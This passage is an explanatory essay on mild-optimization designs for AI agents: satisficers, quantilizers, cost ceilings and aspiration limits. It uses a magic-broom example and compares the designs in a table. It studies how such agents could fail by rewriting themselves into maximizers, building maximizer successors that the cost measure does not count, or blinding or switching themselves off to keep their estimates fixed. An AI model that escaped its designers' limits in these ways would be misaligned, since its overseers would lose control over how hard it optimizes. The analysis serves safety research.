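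Criteria that consider only the next step can also produce the result they are meant to prevent. Suppose the broom must carry 20 buckets in five days, can carry at most 8 a day, and tries to avoid heavy loads by carrying as few buckets each day as it can while still being able to finish on time. It carries nothing for two days, then 4 buckets, then the maximum of 8 on each of the last two days.

Dima and colleagues show that the planning effort per decision grows manageably with the number of actions and quantities. Finding the reference policies also seems to be fast, but they have no proof of this and tested it only on randomly generated problems. The 2025 version of the paper proposes safety criteria but doesn't test whether they prevent harm. When there is only one quantity, the reference policies are the ones that maximize and minimize it, so the broom has to work out plan E before it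 can choose something milder.

### Will a mild agent stay mild?

All of these designs could fail if the agent replaces itself. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a maximizer achieves at least as much as a satisficer with the same goal, so becoming a maximizer is an adequate plan for a satisficer. It may also be the easiest plan if the task is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite its own code. According to Arbital, a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but also of others, so it may build another satisficer or a maximizer.

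A comment on Armstrong's post describes a case where a satisficer has to change itself to meet its target. A contestant on a game show wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 or goes on to a round where she can take 9, or refuse and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which isn't enough. If she turns herself into a maximizer before the toss, she will refuse the 9, and her expected prize is exactly 9.

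Other commenters reply that if she chooses a whole strategy in advance, she can pick "refuse the 9" directly and doesn't need to rewrite herself. The success-constrained agent already chooses whole policies, so the game show gives it no reason to rewrite itself. It could still build a maximizer to do the task.

Suppose plan M is to build a success maximizer, which costs 1.5 to build and then spends 1,000 making sure the cauldron is full. If the cost measure includes what the maximizer spends, M costs 1,001.5, and both the minimizer and the broom with a ceiling of 20 reject it. If the measure counts only construction and ignores delegated effort, M's measured cost is 1.5. The minimizer is then certain to build the maximizer, the broom with a ceiling may build it, and an ordered search is likely to find M early.

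A broom that draws from the apprentices' plans will never choose M, since no apprentice has built a maximizer. Arbital considers the important idea in quantilizing to be that becoming a maximizer isn't equally acceptable to the agent. An upper limit of 0.98 on the probability of success also excludes M, which succeeds with probability 0.9999. But Armstrong says only that his doubly bounded agent doesn't turn into a maximizer, "at least not directly".

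Requiring the agent to stay above its threshold in the future doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong argues that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its estimate can't fall if no new information arrives. The oil company had a similar reason to stop the demand figures from arriving.

Arbital suggests allowing an agent to build a successor only if the successor optimizes as mildly as the agent does, and counting any successor's optimizing against the plan. Nobody has turned this into a working rule. Arbital also notes that an agent can end up maximizing without building a successor, because at many points in its reasoning, taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one.

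### How they compare with minimizing

| Design | What it guarantees | What the designer must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizing cost | Required probability at the lowest recorded cost | A cost measure that holds up under a hard search | Finds plans the measure understates, and has no limit on cost |
| Cost ceiling | Required probability within the ceiling, or no action | Roughly what the task normally costs | May pick a harmful plan, and is certain to if only that plan fits |
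| Ordered search | Required probability, with easier groups tried first | A rough ranking of plans by effort | Harmful plans that look easy come early |
| Draw from adequate trusted plans | Required probability, and harm at most 1/m times normal | A trusted distribution | Adequate plans may be very rare |
| Quantilizer | Harm at most 1/q times normal | A trusted distribution | May not succeed often enough |
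| Aspirations | Expected results within the chosen range | A model of the world and good safety criteria | Extreme results can average out to an acceptable one |

All the guarantees of success depend on the estimated probabilities being right. Choosing at random among the plans that pass helps a little, because the agent no longer favors low-cost plans that passed only through estimation error.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, doubts that satisficers and quantilizers are worth the loss in performance. It expects them to perform significantly worse because they restrict all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts. On a menu without F, the minimizer's cost is 3, while a broom that draws from the apprentices' adequate plans with a ceiling of 20 has an average cost of 4.2. With F on the menu, the intended costs are 52 for the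 minimizer and 5.6 for the broom. If plans like F are at all common, this protection is well worth the extra 1.2. But the broom's cost is this low only because apprentices already know how to fill a cauldron. If people want an agent because it can find plans that they can't, keeping it close to human plans could remove most of its value.
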